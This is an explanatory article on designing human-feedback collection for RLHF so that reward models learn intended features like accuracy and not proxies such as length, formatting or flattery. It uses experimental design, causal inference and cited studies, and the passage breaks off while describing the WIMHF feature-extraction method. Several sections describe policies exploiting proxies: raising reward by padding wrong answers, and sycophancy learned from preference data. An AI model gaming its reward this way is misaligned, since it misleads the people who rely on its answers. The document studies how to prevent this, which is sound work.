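# Designing the collection of human feedback so that AI systems learn the intended features and not proxies

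## How feedback trains a model and how a proxy can enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer training process, which also includes newer methods that reward answers a program can check. The feedback consists mainly of demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is an example of the wanted behaviour, such as a full answer written by a person. A comparison is a choice between two answers to the same prompt.

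Both forms record what a person approved of, but usually not why. If people want accurate answers, and the accurate answers in the data also happen to be long, a model can learn to write long answers. Here accuracy is the *intended feature*, the property the team means to reward, and length is a *proxy*, a property that occurs with accuracy in the data and that the model can learn in its place. Statisticians have had methods for this kind of problem for about a century, in the branch of statistics called experimental design, which covers how to plan data collection so that an analyst can tell causes apart.

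### From judgements to a trained model

Training usually runs in three stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes them in statistical terms. Developers start from a language model that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. They first train it further on demonstrations, adjusting it so that the tokens the human writer chose become more probable. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produces the first version of the *policy*, the model whose behaviour the training shapes. A demonstration comes without a rejected alternative. The model imitates the writer's facts, tone and length together, and the example doesn't show which of them mattered.

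Next come the comparisons. An annotator sees a *response pair*, two answers to one prompt, and picks the better. People generally find this easier than writing an ideal answer themselves. From many such choices the developers train a *reward model*, often a copy of the language model with a new final layer that gives each answer a single score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

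P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose answer A scores 3.0 and answer B scores 0.8. The difference is 2.2, and sigmoid(2.2) is about 0.90, so the model predicts that annotators will choose A nine times in ten. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.90, or about 0.1. If the annotator chose B, it is −ln 0.10, or about 2.3, and the scores move much further. The label is also relative, since, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer may be wrong and only less wrong than the other.

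In the last stage, the policy writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. No annotator needs to read these answers, so whatever the reward model has learned about length affects every score. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the response pairs, using the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training as its score. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula and is just as exposed to proxies.

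### Accurate answers that are also longer

Liu and colleagues illustrate their survey with a response pair from PRISM, a public collection of human judgements. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model replies with just "Jacob Zuma", which is out of date. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. It is more accurate, but also longer, more cautious and more polite, and a single choice gives a reward model no way to identify which of these qualities led to the preference.

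Suppose a team has collected 1,000 response pairs, each with one accurate and one inaccurate answer. The accurate answer is the longer one in 900 pairs and the shorter one in the other 100. The annotators care only about accuracy and pick the accurate answer nine times in ten, and their errors are unrelated to length. A reward model that scored accuracy perfectly would predict 900 of the 1,000 labels. One that scored only length would predict 820. These are the 810 pairs in which the accurate answer was longer and the annotator chose it, and the 10 in which it was shorter and the annotator made an error.

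That gap of 80 labels may not be enough to steer training towards accuracy, because length is much easier to detect than accuracy. Suppose the reward model can identify the accurate answer in only 75% of pairs, again with errors unrelated to length. When its estimate of accuracy favours one answer and length favours the other, the odds are three to one that the longer answer is the accurate one (0.9 × 0.25 against 0.1 × 0.75). A model that fits the labels well will therefore give length more weight than its own estimate of accuracy. This works on data of the same kind but fails on prompts where the short answer is the right one, and those failures reveal *proxy learning*.

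The 90% in this example is far higher than the overall figure in real data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would match 57 to 58% of the human choices in PRISM and in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models. It also cites evidence that RLHF can greatly amplify a slight skew towards length.

### Through the sample or through the annotators

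In the team's data, length predicts the annotators' choices only because of which answers ended up in the pairs. A proxy that varies with the intended feature in this way is a *confound*, and it can distort what a model learns even when no annotator cares about it.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies this case mathematically, assuming that preferences do not depend on the proxy at all. It shows that training with a simplified, linear form of DPO still "generically" gives the proxy some weight. Collecting more comparisons from the same source does not remove that weight. There is an exception if the model measures accuracy without error, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the more accurate answer is not always the longer one. Such a model would in the limit give length no weight, but real reward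 models do not measure accuracy perfectly.

Their experiments support this. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a plain-language account of the work, describes a small language model that learned to recommend hotels. Price, location, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, while irrelevant details such as lobby size correlated almost perfectly with quality. The model chose correctly in 92% of cases while that correlation held, in 74% once the researchers removed it, and in 64% when they reversed it. In a separate test with neural networks, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. These tasks are synthetic, and their correlation is much stronger than most real ones, but they isolate the confound because no annotator's taste could have influenced the labels. Training by imitation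 does not reliably avoid the problem. Scale Labs evaluated supervised fine-tuning and two kinds of preference training on synthetic tasks, and reports that models often, though not always, did worse when the spurious correlation was stronger.

A proxy can also enter through *annotator bias*, when it changes the annotators' judgements. Suppose the team corrects its sample so that the accurate answer is longer in 500 pairs and shorter in 500, but its annotators are impressed by length. They pick the accurate answer 95% of the time when it is longer and 65% of the time when it is shorter. As a result, they choose the longer answer in 650 of the 1,000 pairs, even though length and accuracy are unrelated in the sample.

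| Collection of 1,000 pairs | Accurate answer longer / shorter | Labels that accuracy predicts | Labels that length predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first sampled, annotators indifferent to length | 900 / 100 | 900 | 820 |
| Balanced, annotators indifferent to length | 500 / 500 | 900 | 500 |
| Balanced, annotators favour length | 500 / 500 | 800 | 650 |

Balanced sampling removes the confound, and length drops to 500 correct predictions, which is no better than chance. But the annotators' bias remains. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the last row gives about 1.8 points of reward for being the accurate answer and 1.2 for being the longer one, which accurately describes what the annotators did. A million more pairs would only make the 1.2 estimate more precise. Balance does make the bias measurable. In unbalanced data, the confound and the bias are hard to tell apart, so the 57% figure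 for real data cannot by itself show whether people like length or whether longer answers tend to be better.

Balancing a sample on one feature, such as length, may still leave it unbalanced on others, such as confidence or formatting.

### Four methods from field trials

In 1919, the statistician Ronald A. Fisher joined Rothamsted Experimental Station, an agricultural research institute in England. Field trials were prone to confounding because a plot that received fertiliser might also lie on better soil. Speed (1990) reports in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* that Fisher introduced blocking and randomization in 1925 and promoted factorial experiments a year later. Fisher (1926) gathered these principles into one essay, *The arrangement of field experiments*. Speed notes that Fisher could not yet have pointed to a single experiment successfully run on them.

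*Randomization* means assigning treatments to units by chance. Fisher argued that a field experiment could give no valid estimate of its error without a random element in the layout of its plots. In feedback collection, randomization means assigning prompts to judges by chance. Much feedback instead comes from users who judge the answers to their own questions. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like those answers more than other people would. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to favor jargon for all users. Under random assignment, lay readers would also judge those answers.

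In *blocking*, the experimenter groups similar units and compares treatments within each group. Each of Fisher's randomised blocks held one plot of every treatment, in random order, so that good soil favoured all treatments alike. A response pair is already a small block, because both answers share a prompt. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper on paired comparisons is titled "Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs". The team in the example would also block by type of prompt. Otherwise, the accurate answer could always be longer for coding questions and always shorter for small talk. The totals would still balance at 500 and 500, but length would predict the label within each type.

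Order effects call for *counterbalancing*, in which each item appears equally often in each position. Piepho (2026), in *Fisher's ideas and the design of field experiments*, describes a forerunner that Fisher discussed, a row of plots in the order ABCDE EDCBA, which gives every treatment the same average position and so cancels a steady drift in the soil. Fisher nonetheless opposed fixed patterns because they make the estimate of error unreliable. For feedback, the team shows the accurate answer first in exactly half of the pairs and chooses that half at random. A looser alternative is to rely on chance alone, as in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), which asked participants to compare videos of a self-driving car and shuffled both the sequence of pairs and the order within each pair. Over 100 pairs, independent coin flips can easily put the accurate answer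 first 42 or 58 times.

A *factorial design* includes every combination of the chosen features, or a balanced fraction of them. Fisher (1934), in *The Contributions of Rothamsted to the Development of the Science of Statistics*, explained the advantage with a trial of 144 plots. If the trial is split into three experiments for three questions, each question gets 48 plots, whereas in a factorial layout all 144 plots help answer every question. With accuracy and length as the features, there are four kinds of answer (accurate and long, accurate and short, inaccurate and long, inaccurate and short) and six ways to pair two different kinds. The team's first sample contains only two of these six pairings. It has no pair in which the answers are equally accurate but differ in length, and such pairs show most directly how length alone affects a judgement.

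The analogy with farming is imperfect because an agronomist can add phosphate to any plot, but a team cannot make an answer more accurate without changing anything else. Correcting an error often takes an extra sentence. A team can randomize who judges an answer and where it appears on the screen, but the features of the text occur together, and separating them requires deliberate selection or rewriting.

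### Where the team has a choice

Length can become attached to accuracy at four points in the collection of comparisons, and each gives the team something to control.

A proxy can first enter through the prompts, depending on their mix and who writes them. Some types of question draw longer answers than others, which is a reason to block by question type. Lambert also notes that it is an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers. The worry is sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user. Separating the two roles would help with that, but it makes long conversations impractical because the writer has to wait for someone else's verdict before continuing.

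Developers choose which models write the responses and which responses are compared. Pairing a strong, wordy model with a weak, terse one produces many comparisons like the South African example. Factorial selection is the natural remedy, but developers usually want answers from the model they are training, or a close relative, because such data seem to work better. That model, however, may seldom write anything both short and accurate.

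Presentation includes order, layout, the wording of the instructions and whether annotators may declare a tie. Counterbalancing deals with order, but there is less guidance on the rest. Lambert calls interface design more of an art than a science and says there has been little study of how subtle changes affect the people using it.

Last, the team chooses its annotators and what to ask of them. If annotators prefer longer responses, assigning them to prompts at random spreads that preference evenly across the prompts but doesn't remove it from the labels. This problem arises differently with demonstrations, because annotators write the responses themselves. If the most careful writers are also the wordiest, the more accurate responses will also tend to be longer.

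## When the data can separate an intended feature from a proxy

However a team collects feedback, it needs a way to judge whether the labels can separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar take one from causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with predicting the effects of interventions. They set out conditions under which a team can use recorded preferences to infer what annotators would have chosen in cases they never saw.

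### Responses as treatments and labels as outcomes

In this framework, collecting preferences is like running a drug trial. The annotator is the patient, the treatment is a prompt x with its two responses, y and y′, and the outcome is the label L, which is 1 if the annotator prefers y and 0 if they prefer y′. Every annotator has a *potential outcome* L(x; y, y′) for every pair they might have seen, but the dataset holds labels only for the pairs they did see. A reward model has to predict the rest. For example, if a policy starts to pad its answers, the reward model must in effect predict what annotators would choose if an answer were twice as long and no more accurate.

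*Consistency* means that L = L(X; Y, Y′), where X, Y and Y′ are what the annotator actually received. An analyst can then treat a recorded label as a reaction to that particular pair. Consistency fails if the label also depends on something outside the pair, such as which answer appeared on the left.

*Unconfoundedness* means that L(x; y, y′) is independent of (X, Y, Y′) for every possible pair, so which pair a person sees is unrelated to what they prefer. The analyst can then treat the people who judged a pair as representative of those who did not. Random assignment ensures this, but the condition fails when medical experts judge answers to their own questions.

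*Overlap*, which statisticians also call positivity, means that 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1, so that every pair of interest has some chance of appearing. Without it, an estimate has to extrapolate beyond the data. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*, a study of churchgoing and well-being, points out that overlap is the only one of these three conditions that an analyst can check directly against data.

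If all three hold, then

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

The left side is the share of all annotators who would prefer y, and the right side is the share who did so among those who saw the pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that share determines the gap in reward between the two responses.

### From whole texts to features

Overlap is hopeless as a condition on whole texts. A dataset contains a minute fraction of all possible answers, and often only one person judges each pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore add *latent sufficiency*, the assumption that a limited set of features accounts for the reward:

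R(x, y) = R(z_X, z_T).

Here z_X stands for features of the prompt, such as its topic or the type of task, and z_T for features of the response, such as its accuracy and length. Under latent sufficiency, two pairs with the same features have the same expected label, so conclusions can carry over to new texts. Overlap then has to hold only for combinations of features: 0 < P(Z_X = z_X, Z_T = z_T, Z′_T = z′_T) < 1.

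Even this weaker condition can fail, because some features rarely occur together. Complete answers are rarely succinct, and models rarely answer a professional question in an informal tone. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* distinguishes between combinations that are possible but missing from the data and combinations that are impossible. A team can fill the first kind of gap by writing the missing examples, such as short, accurate answers, but it can't fill the second. For example, no 20-word answer satisfies a request for a 500-word essay, so for that prompt the effect of length can't be defined separately from the effect of following the instruction. A team can check for either kind of gap only if it has measured the features involved.

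### What a correlation costs

Suppose the team again has 1,000 response pairs, each with one accurate and one inaccurate answer. Call the answers A and B in random order. Let a be +1 if A is the accurate answer and −1 if B is, and let l be +1 if A is the longer answer and −1 if B is. The reward model then has two weights to estimate:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w_a·a + w_l·l).

The correlation ρ between a and l is the share of pairs in which the accurate answer is longer, minus the share in which it is shorter. Liu and colleagues give the formula for how much a single comparison adds to what an analyst knows about the weights. It is p(1 − p) times the products of the feature differences, where p is the probability of the choice. When both weights are near zero, p is about one half and p(1 − p) is about one quarter. Adding up n comparisons and inverting the resulting matrix gives, for each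 weight,

variance = 4 / (n(1 − ρ²)).

| Accurate answer longer / shorter | ρ | Variance relative to balance | Standard error of each weight | Pairs needed to match 1,000 balanced ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 500 | 0 | 1 | 0.063 | 1,000 |
| 800 / 200 | 0.6 | 1.56 | 0.079 | 1,563 |
| 900 / 100 | 0.8 | 2.78 | 0.105 | 2,778 |
| 950 / 50 | 0.9 | 5.26 | 0.145 | 5,263 |
| 1,000 / 0 | 1 | infinite | none | no number is enough |

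Pairs in which the accurate answer is longer give information only about the sum of the weights, w_a + w_l, and pairs in which it is shorter only about the difference, w_a − w_l. An analyst needs both kinds to estimate either weight. With 950 pairs of the first kind and 50 of the second, the variance of the estimate equals 1/950 + 1/50, and the 1/50 term makes up 95% of it. Adding 50 more of the rarer pairs would cut the variance by almost half. The team would need about 900 more pairs from its original source to get the same improvement.

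The formula assumes weak preferences. If annotators pick the accurate answer nine times in ten and ignore length, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.09 and every variance in the table rises by a factor of 2.8, but the ratios between rows stay the same. Nearly certain choices provide little information, which matters for methods that select pairs by their expected information.

*A Simple Method of Sample Size Calculation for Linear and Logistic Regression* (Hsieh, Bloch and Larsen, 1998) recommends the same factor for planning medical studies. In 80 simulations of logistic regression with eight yes-or-no variables, the factor closely tracked the actual rise in variance. To cover several proxies at once, the paper replaces ρ² with R², the share of the variation in one feature that all the others jointly explain. Suppose accuracy has a correlation of 0.5 with each of length, formatting and confidence,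 and these three are uncorrelated with one another. Any one of them alone would raise the variance of the accuracy weight by a third. Together they give an R² of 0.75, which multiplies the variance by four.

At ρ = 1, no number of pairs can separate the two weights, so a model with w_a = 2.2 and w_l = 0 makes the same predictions as one with w_a = 0 and w_l = 2.2. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves a general result that covers this case. For rewards that are linear in known features, the estimation error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, but only if the error is weighted by how much the feature differences vary in the data. In the running example, the squared error by that measure is e_a² + 2ρ·e_a·e_l + e_l², where e_a and e_l are the errors in the two weights. An estimate that is one point too low on accuracy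 and one point too high on length has a squared error of 2 in balanced data, 0.2 at ρ = 0.9 and zero at ρ = 1, so at ρ = 1 the guarantee places no limit on this mistake.

Errors in a fitted reward matter once a policy is trained to maximise it. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which a policy that maximises the fitted reward scores at least 0.1 points below the best policy on average, however many comparisons were used to fit the reward. A policy that also discounts actions that are rare in the data approaches the best one if the data meet certain coverage conditions.

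### When the model detects accuracy imperfectly

An analyst who knows which answer in each pair is accurate could tell from the team's first sample of 900 and 100 pairs that length hardly matters. With annotators who are right nine times in ten, the estimated weights would be about 2.2 for accuracy and 0 for length, and the variance formula gives each a standard error of 0.18. But the formula doesn't account for the fact that a reward model has to infer from the text which answer is accurate.

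Suppose, as before, that the model identifies the accurate answer in only 75% of pairs. With balanced data and unlimited comparisons, the best-fitting weights are 0.85 for the model's own estimate of accuracy and 0 for length. At ρ = 0.6 they are 0.71 and 0.94, and at ρ = 0.9 they are 0.36 and 1.69. The annotators ignore length, so it gets weight only because it helps predict accuracy when the model's own estimate is imperfect. Balancing the data removes that weight, however good or poor the estimate is.

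*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation of the same mechanism. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality and the length of a response, while preference depends only on quality. A linear regression on length and an estimate of quality gives length a weight of about 0.53, so a policy could raise its reward by about 0.53 for each added unit of length without improving the response. If the regression used the true quality instead of an estimate, the effect of engagement on both variables would not give length this weight.

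### The UltraFeedback experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the cost of correlation with real text. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses with AI-generated scores from 0 to 5 for several qualities, and chose two of these: truthfulness (z1) and instruction-following (z2). They defined the reward as

r = z1/4 + 3·z2/4

and labelled the response with the higher reward as the preferred one, breaking ties at random. From the full dataset they drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs, in which the differences in the two scores had correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

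The researchers trained three reward models for each correlation, using the text and the labels but not the scores. Each model was a small neural network that took as input a fixed numerical representation of the text from the language model Llama-3-8B. The researchers tested the models on 15,000 new pairs with the same correlation as in training, and on 15,000 shifted pairs in which the response with the better truthfulness score always had the worse instruction-following score. The correlation in the shifted set was −0.8.

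| Correlation in training | Accuracy on familiar data (%) | Accuracy on shifted data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3 ± 0.2 | 64.5 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 68.3 ± 0.2 | 62.0 ± 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 67.8 ± 0.2 | 59.7 ± 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 67.6 ± 0.2 | 57.8 ± 0.1 |

Guessing would score 50%. As the correlation rose, the models lost less than two points on familiar data, so a team that tested only on such data would hardly notice. On shifted data they lost almost seven. Even the models trained on uncorrelated data did worse on the shifted set, probably because each option in a pair there is better on some qualities and worse on others, and the difference in reward tends to be smaller. The decline down the last column is therefore better evidence that the correlation did harm than the gap between the columns is.

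Across all of UltraFeedback, the correlation between the two scores is 0.63. Without rebalancing, the data would therefore fall close to the third row, almost five points below the balanced set on shifted pairs.

The experiment isolates correlation well, since the labels follow a known rule and no annotator could have introduced bias. But it is narrow, with only one dataset and one underlying language model. Both qualities count towards the reward, so the experiment measures how well a model divides credit between two wanted features, whereas length in the running example has no value.

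Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard the decline as a problem of statistical efficiency, because the data still allowed separation. If the score differences follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs in which they have opposite signs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% at ρ = 0, 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. The most correlated training set would contain about 2,150 such informative pairs, and with unlimited data a model could in principle recover the true rule.

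Lower efficiency in estimating the two weights cannot be the whole explanation, though. At ρ = 0.9, a sample of 15,000 is as informative as about 2,850 balanced pairs, which would be ample for estimating the weights if the scores were known. The reward models also had to learn to recognise truthfulness and instruction-following from labels that seldom distinguished them. The experiment used training sets of one size, so it does not show how quickly more data would help. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), which tests reward models for simulated robots, reports that standard methods improved only marginally between 200 and 2,000 comparisons and then stopped improving, because further data of the same kind reinforced their reliance on spurious features. Moya and colleagues likewise saw no improvement on reversed data from a far larger increase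 in training data.

### Features whose effects depend on each other

The model with two weights assumes that length is worth the same in an accurate answer as in an inaccurate one. The team cannot test this with its 1,000 pairs, even if they are split 500 to 500, because every pair compares either an accurate long answer with an inaccurate short one or an accurate short answer with an inaccurate long one.

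Suppose annotators give an accurate long answer 3 points, an accurate short one 2 and any inaccurate answer 0. If the data only compare accurate long answers with inaccurate short ones, and accurate short answers with inaccurate long ones, the gaps are 3 and 2. Weights of 2.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for length reproduce both exactly. But these weights also predict that annotators will choose the longer of two inaccurate answers 62% of the time, when they would be indifferent. A policy could therefore raise its score by padding its wrong answers, and the fit to the training data would not reveal the problem. Full overlap would reveal it, because it requires comparisons between equally accurate answers of different lengths.

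The value of a feature can also depend on the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that prompts rarely just raise the score of every answer by the same amount, an effect that would cancel out when two answers are compared. They give the example of conciseness, whose best level is higher in a summary than in creative writing. They write the reward as β(z − γ)², where z is conciseness and γ is the best level for the task. If β is −4 and γ is 0.8 for summaries and 0.3 for stories, annotators choosing between answers with conciseness of 0.8 and 0.3 would pick the more concise summary 73% of the time and the more concise story 27% of the time. When the two tasks are pooled in equal numbers, annotators pick the more concise answer 50% of the time, so conciseness appears not to matter.

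To estimate such effects, a team needs overlap within each type of prompt, so each estimate rests on less data. If the 1,000 pairs are split evenly among eight types, each type has 125. At ρ = 0.9, the accurate answer is the shorter one in only about six of those 125, and the standard error of the length weight within a type is 0.41, compared with 0.18 for balanced pairs. Overlap must also hold across annotators with different aims, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar examine in a separate experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness.

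They also caution that their conditions are sufficient for separating effects but not necessary. If length is worth the same in every answer, two pairings are enough to estimate both weights, because that assumption replaces the missing comparisons. Data from several environments can also help, even if no single environment has much overlap, because a rule that relies on length will fit badly wherever the link between length and accuracy changes. Both approaches replace data with an assumption that the team should have a reason to believe.

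### Features that nobody measured

Latent sufficiency concerns all the features that affect the reward, including any that the team has overlooked. Random assignment does not help with overlooked features, because it does not change the texts. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, make this point about political science experiments in which researchers show people different messages and attribute the difference in response to one feature of the text. They reviewed 51 articles from two leading journals, and 29 of the articles reported survey experiments. In about two thirds of those, another feature, which was not measured, could have produced the effect.

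They use negative campaign advertisements to illustrate the problem. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of advertisement, and negativity reduces turnout by 5 percentage points in the first kind and by 11 in the second. The true average effect is 8 points. If the second kind makes up two thirds of the advertisements that are not negative but only a quarter of the negative ones, simply comparing negative advertisements with the rest gives an estimate of 10.7 points, even with random assignment.

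An unmeasured feature won't bias such a comparison only if it is independent of the feature under study or has no effect on the response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the stronger claim that omitting any cause necessarily leads to bias, but Fong and Grimmer, whom they cite for this, require only one of these two conditions to hold. In the running example, suppose the team has balanced accuracy against length but forgotten about confidence. If a confident tone has a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy, none with length, and a weight of 0.5 in the annotators' choices, the estimated weight for accuracy will be about 0.3 too high. The reward model can also learn the tone as a proxy, since it receives the whole text.

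According to Fong and Grimmer, one advantage of working with text is that every possible confound of this sort is on the page, so researchers can go back and measure a feature once they have thought of it. They recommend starting with features that are common in the texts and likely to affect the response, and they warn against adjusting for any consequence of the feature under study. By that standard, a sentence that corrects an error is part of an answer's accuracy, and removing it to equalise length would remove part of what the team means to reward. An opening that restates the question only adds length, so the team can safely vary it.

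## Listing and measuring the proxies in preference data

An overlooked feature can bias the team's estimates no matter how carefully the team assigns annotators. The team therefore starts by writing down which features the feedback should reward, which other features a model might learn instead, and how to measure each. It can then check a pilot or an existing dataset against this list.

### Writing the list before collecting

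For the running example, the list might begin like this:

| Feature | Role | Measure | When the team wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | intended | an expert checks each claim | always |
| Length | proxy | word count | the prompt calls for detail |
| Lists, headings, bold text | proxy | count of formatting marks | the user asks for steps or a list |
| Jargon | proxy | yes/no label | the question is technical |
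| Agreement with the user | proxy | scale from challenge to endorsement | the user is right |
| Vagueness | proxy | yes/no label | rarely |
| Refusal | depends on the prompt | yes/no label | the request is harmful |

The last column is needed because few proxies are bad in every answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label answers for lists and jargon, with prompts that also asked whether the user wanted a list or had posed a technical question. Agreement also has to be judged in context, since it is flattery only when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) built an automatic grader that first judges whether the user's claim is valid and then rates the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader agreed with the majority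 of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. A team should check any automatic measure against human labels in a similar way, because errors in measuring a feature tend to hide its effect.

Length needs a more careful definition than a word count. *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 judge answers of different lengths. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones, but an answer pasted three times over lost to a single copy. GPT-4 was evidently responding to the added information rather than the word count. Human judges may differ, but the team should decide in advance whether it wants the extra information. If it does, only length that adds no information is a proxy.

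It also helps to write down the intended direction of each effect. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model built from named behaviours and fitted to choices that an AI model made under a written set of principles. The principles discouraged sycophancy, yet the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive. Recording the intended direction beforehand makes such a conflict noticeable, and makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever the annotators liked was intended.

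Some entries will concern an answer's source or position rather than its wording. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and found biases towards the styles of particular language models and towards answers in a particular position, so the team should record which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. The team should also measure all the proxies on the same pairs, since they tend to occur together. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, sycophancy and expressed confidence are the features most likely to replace length as proxies when a developer suppresses it.

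### Checking a pilot

For each feature, the team needs to count the pilot pairs in which the two answers differ on that feature, since the other pairs provide no information about it. The team also needs to count how often annotators chose the answer with the feature in those pairs. For example, if 90 of a pilot's 200 pairs compare a list with plain prose, and annotators choose the list in 60 of those 90, the list is chosen 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 76%.

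Detecting a weaker skew takes a much larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55% at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 780 pairs that differ on the feature. If only 45% of pairs differ, as in this pilot, the team needs to collect about 1,700 pairs in total.

These counts cannot separate a confound from annotator bias. If the team has also checked the answers for accuracy, it can compare how often annotators chose the accurate answer when it was longer and when it was shorter. In the running example, both rates are 90% for annotators who ignore length, but they are 95% and 65% for those who favour longer answers. A 200-pair pilot from the original source would have only about 20 pairs in which the accurate answer is shorter, just enough to detect that 30-point gap but too few to detect a 10-point one.

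*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports a trial of this kind of comparison on data with a planted, meaningless token. The trial measured each cue's predictive power by AUC, the probability that the cue ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A cue that depended on the token had an AUC of 0.70 overall and 0.50 within groups alike in the suspect feature. Two genuine signs of quality kept their predictive power within groups. However, statistical tests flagged only 6 of 68 known nuisance criteria, and the audit relied on a blind judgement of what each criterion described to catch the rest. A team therefore still needs to decide which features it considers incidental.

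### How large the common proxies are

Length is the proxy with the longest history of documentation. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three datasets and found that always choosing the longer answer would match 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, a set of human judgements of long answers to open questions. The figure was 59.6% for technical answers ranked by upvotes and 63.1% for a dataset with machine-made preferences. Even with these apparently modest skews, the scores of reward models trained on the three datasets correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. On WebGPT, reinforcement learning raised the average reward almost entirely by making answers longer, and only 2% of the gain remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length.

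The researchers suggested why the reliance was strong even though the skew was slight. Their reward models had low confidence on most pairs, and their high-confidence predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. A few easy examples may therefore have had a disproportionate influence. Those experiments used old language models with 7 billion parameters, but Hu and colleagues later found that preferred answers were generally longer in 14 widely used datasets, and Fein and colleagues still found length bias in 2026.

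Formatting can have a large effect on a reward model even when it is rare in the preference data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted formatting in several datasets. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, lists appeared in 38.8% of preferred answers and 31.7% of the others, and bold text appeared in 7.6% and 4.5%. In a much larger mixture of datasets, bold text appeared in only 2.4% of preferred answers and 1.7% of the others. Yet a reward model trained on that mixture chose the bold version in 95.5% of pairs that were identical except for the bold text.

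A reward model can learn a proxy from very little data. In an experiment, the same researchers removed every example with a list from a training set, and the resulting reward model chose lists in 51% of test pairs. Adding about 100 pairs in which the list always won, or 0.14% of the data, raised the rate to 71.5%. The added pairs were perfectly consistent, unlike real labels, but the result is a reason to keep rare features on the list of proxies.

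The evidence that annotators prefer flattery is weaker than commonly thought. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable answers were in Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF (comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers) and Community Alignment (comparisons by annotators in five countries). The share of pairs in which annotators preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Excluding the many pairs whose answers were equally agreeable, annotators chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena and 52% in Community Alignment.

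Much of this preference was appropriate. When the user made a valid factual claim, the difference was more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Arena. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. But agreement becomes a confound if most users in the data are right, so the researchers recommend checking and balancing the data separately for valid and invalid claims.

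A skew in the labels does not establish that preference training caused a model's behaviour. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to test three small open models for sycophancy at successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The team should therefore measure each proxy in its starting model as well as in its labels.

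### Finding features that nobody listed

People who list proxies by hand can include only the ones they think of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces WIMHF, a method that extracts candidate features directly from the response pairs.

They first convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features. Theirs has 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of it and negative when B does.

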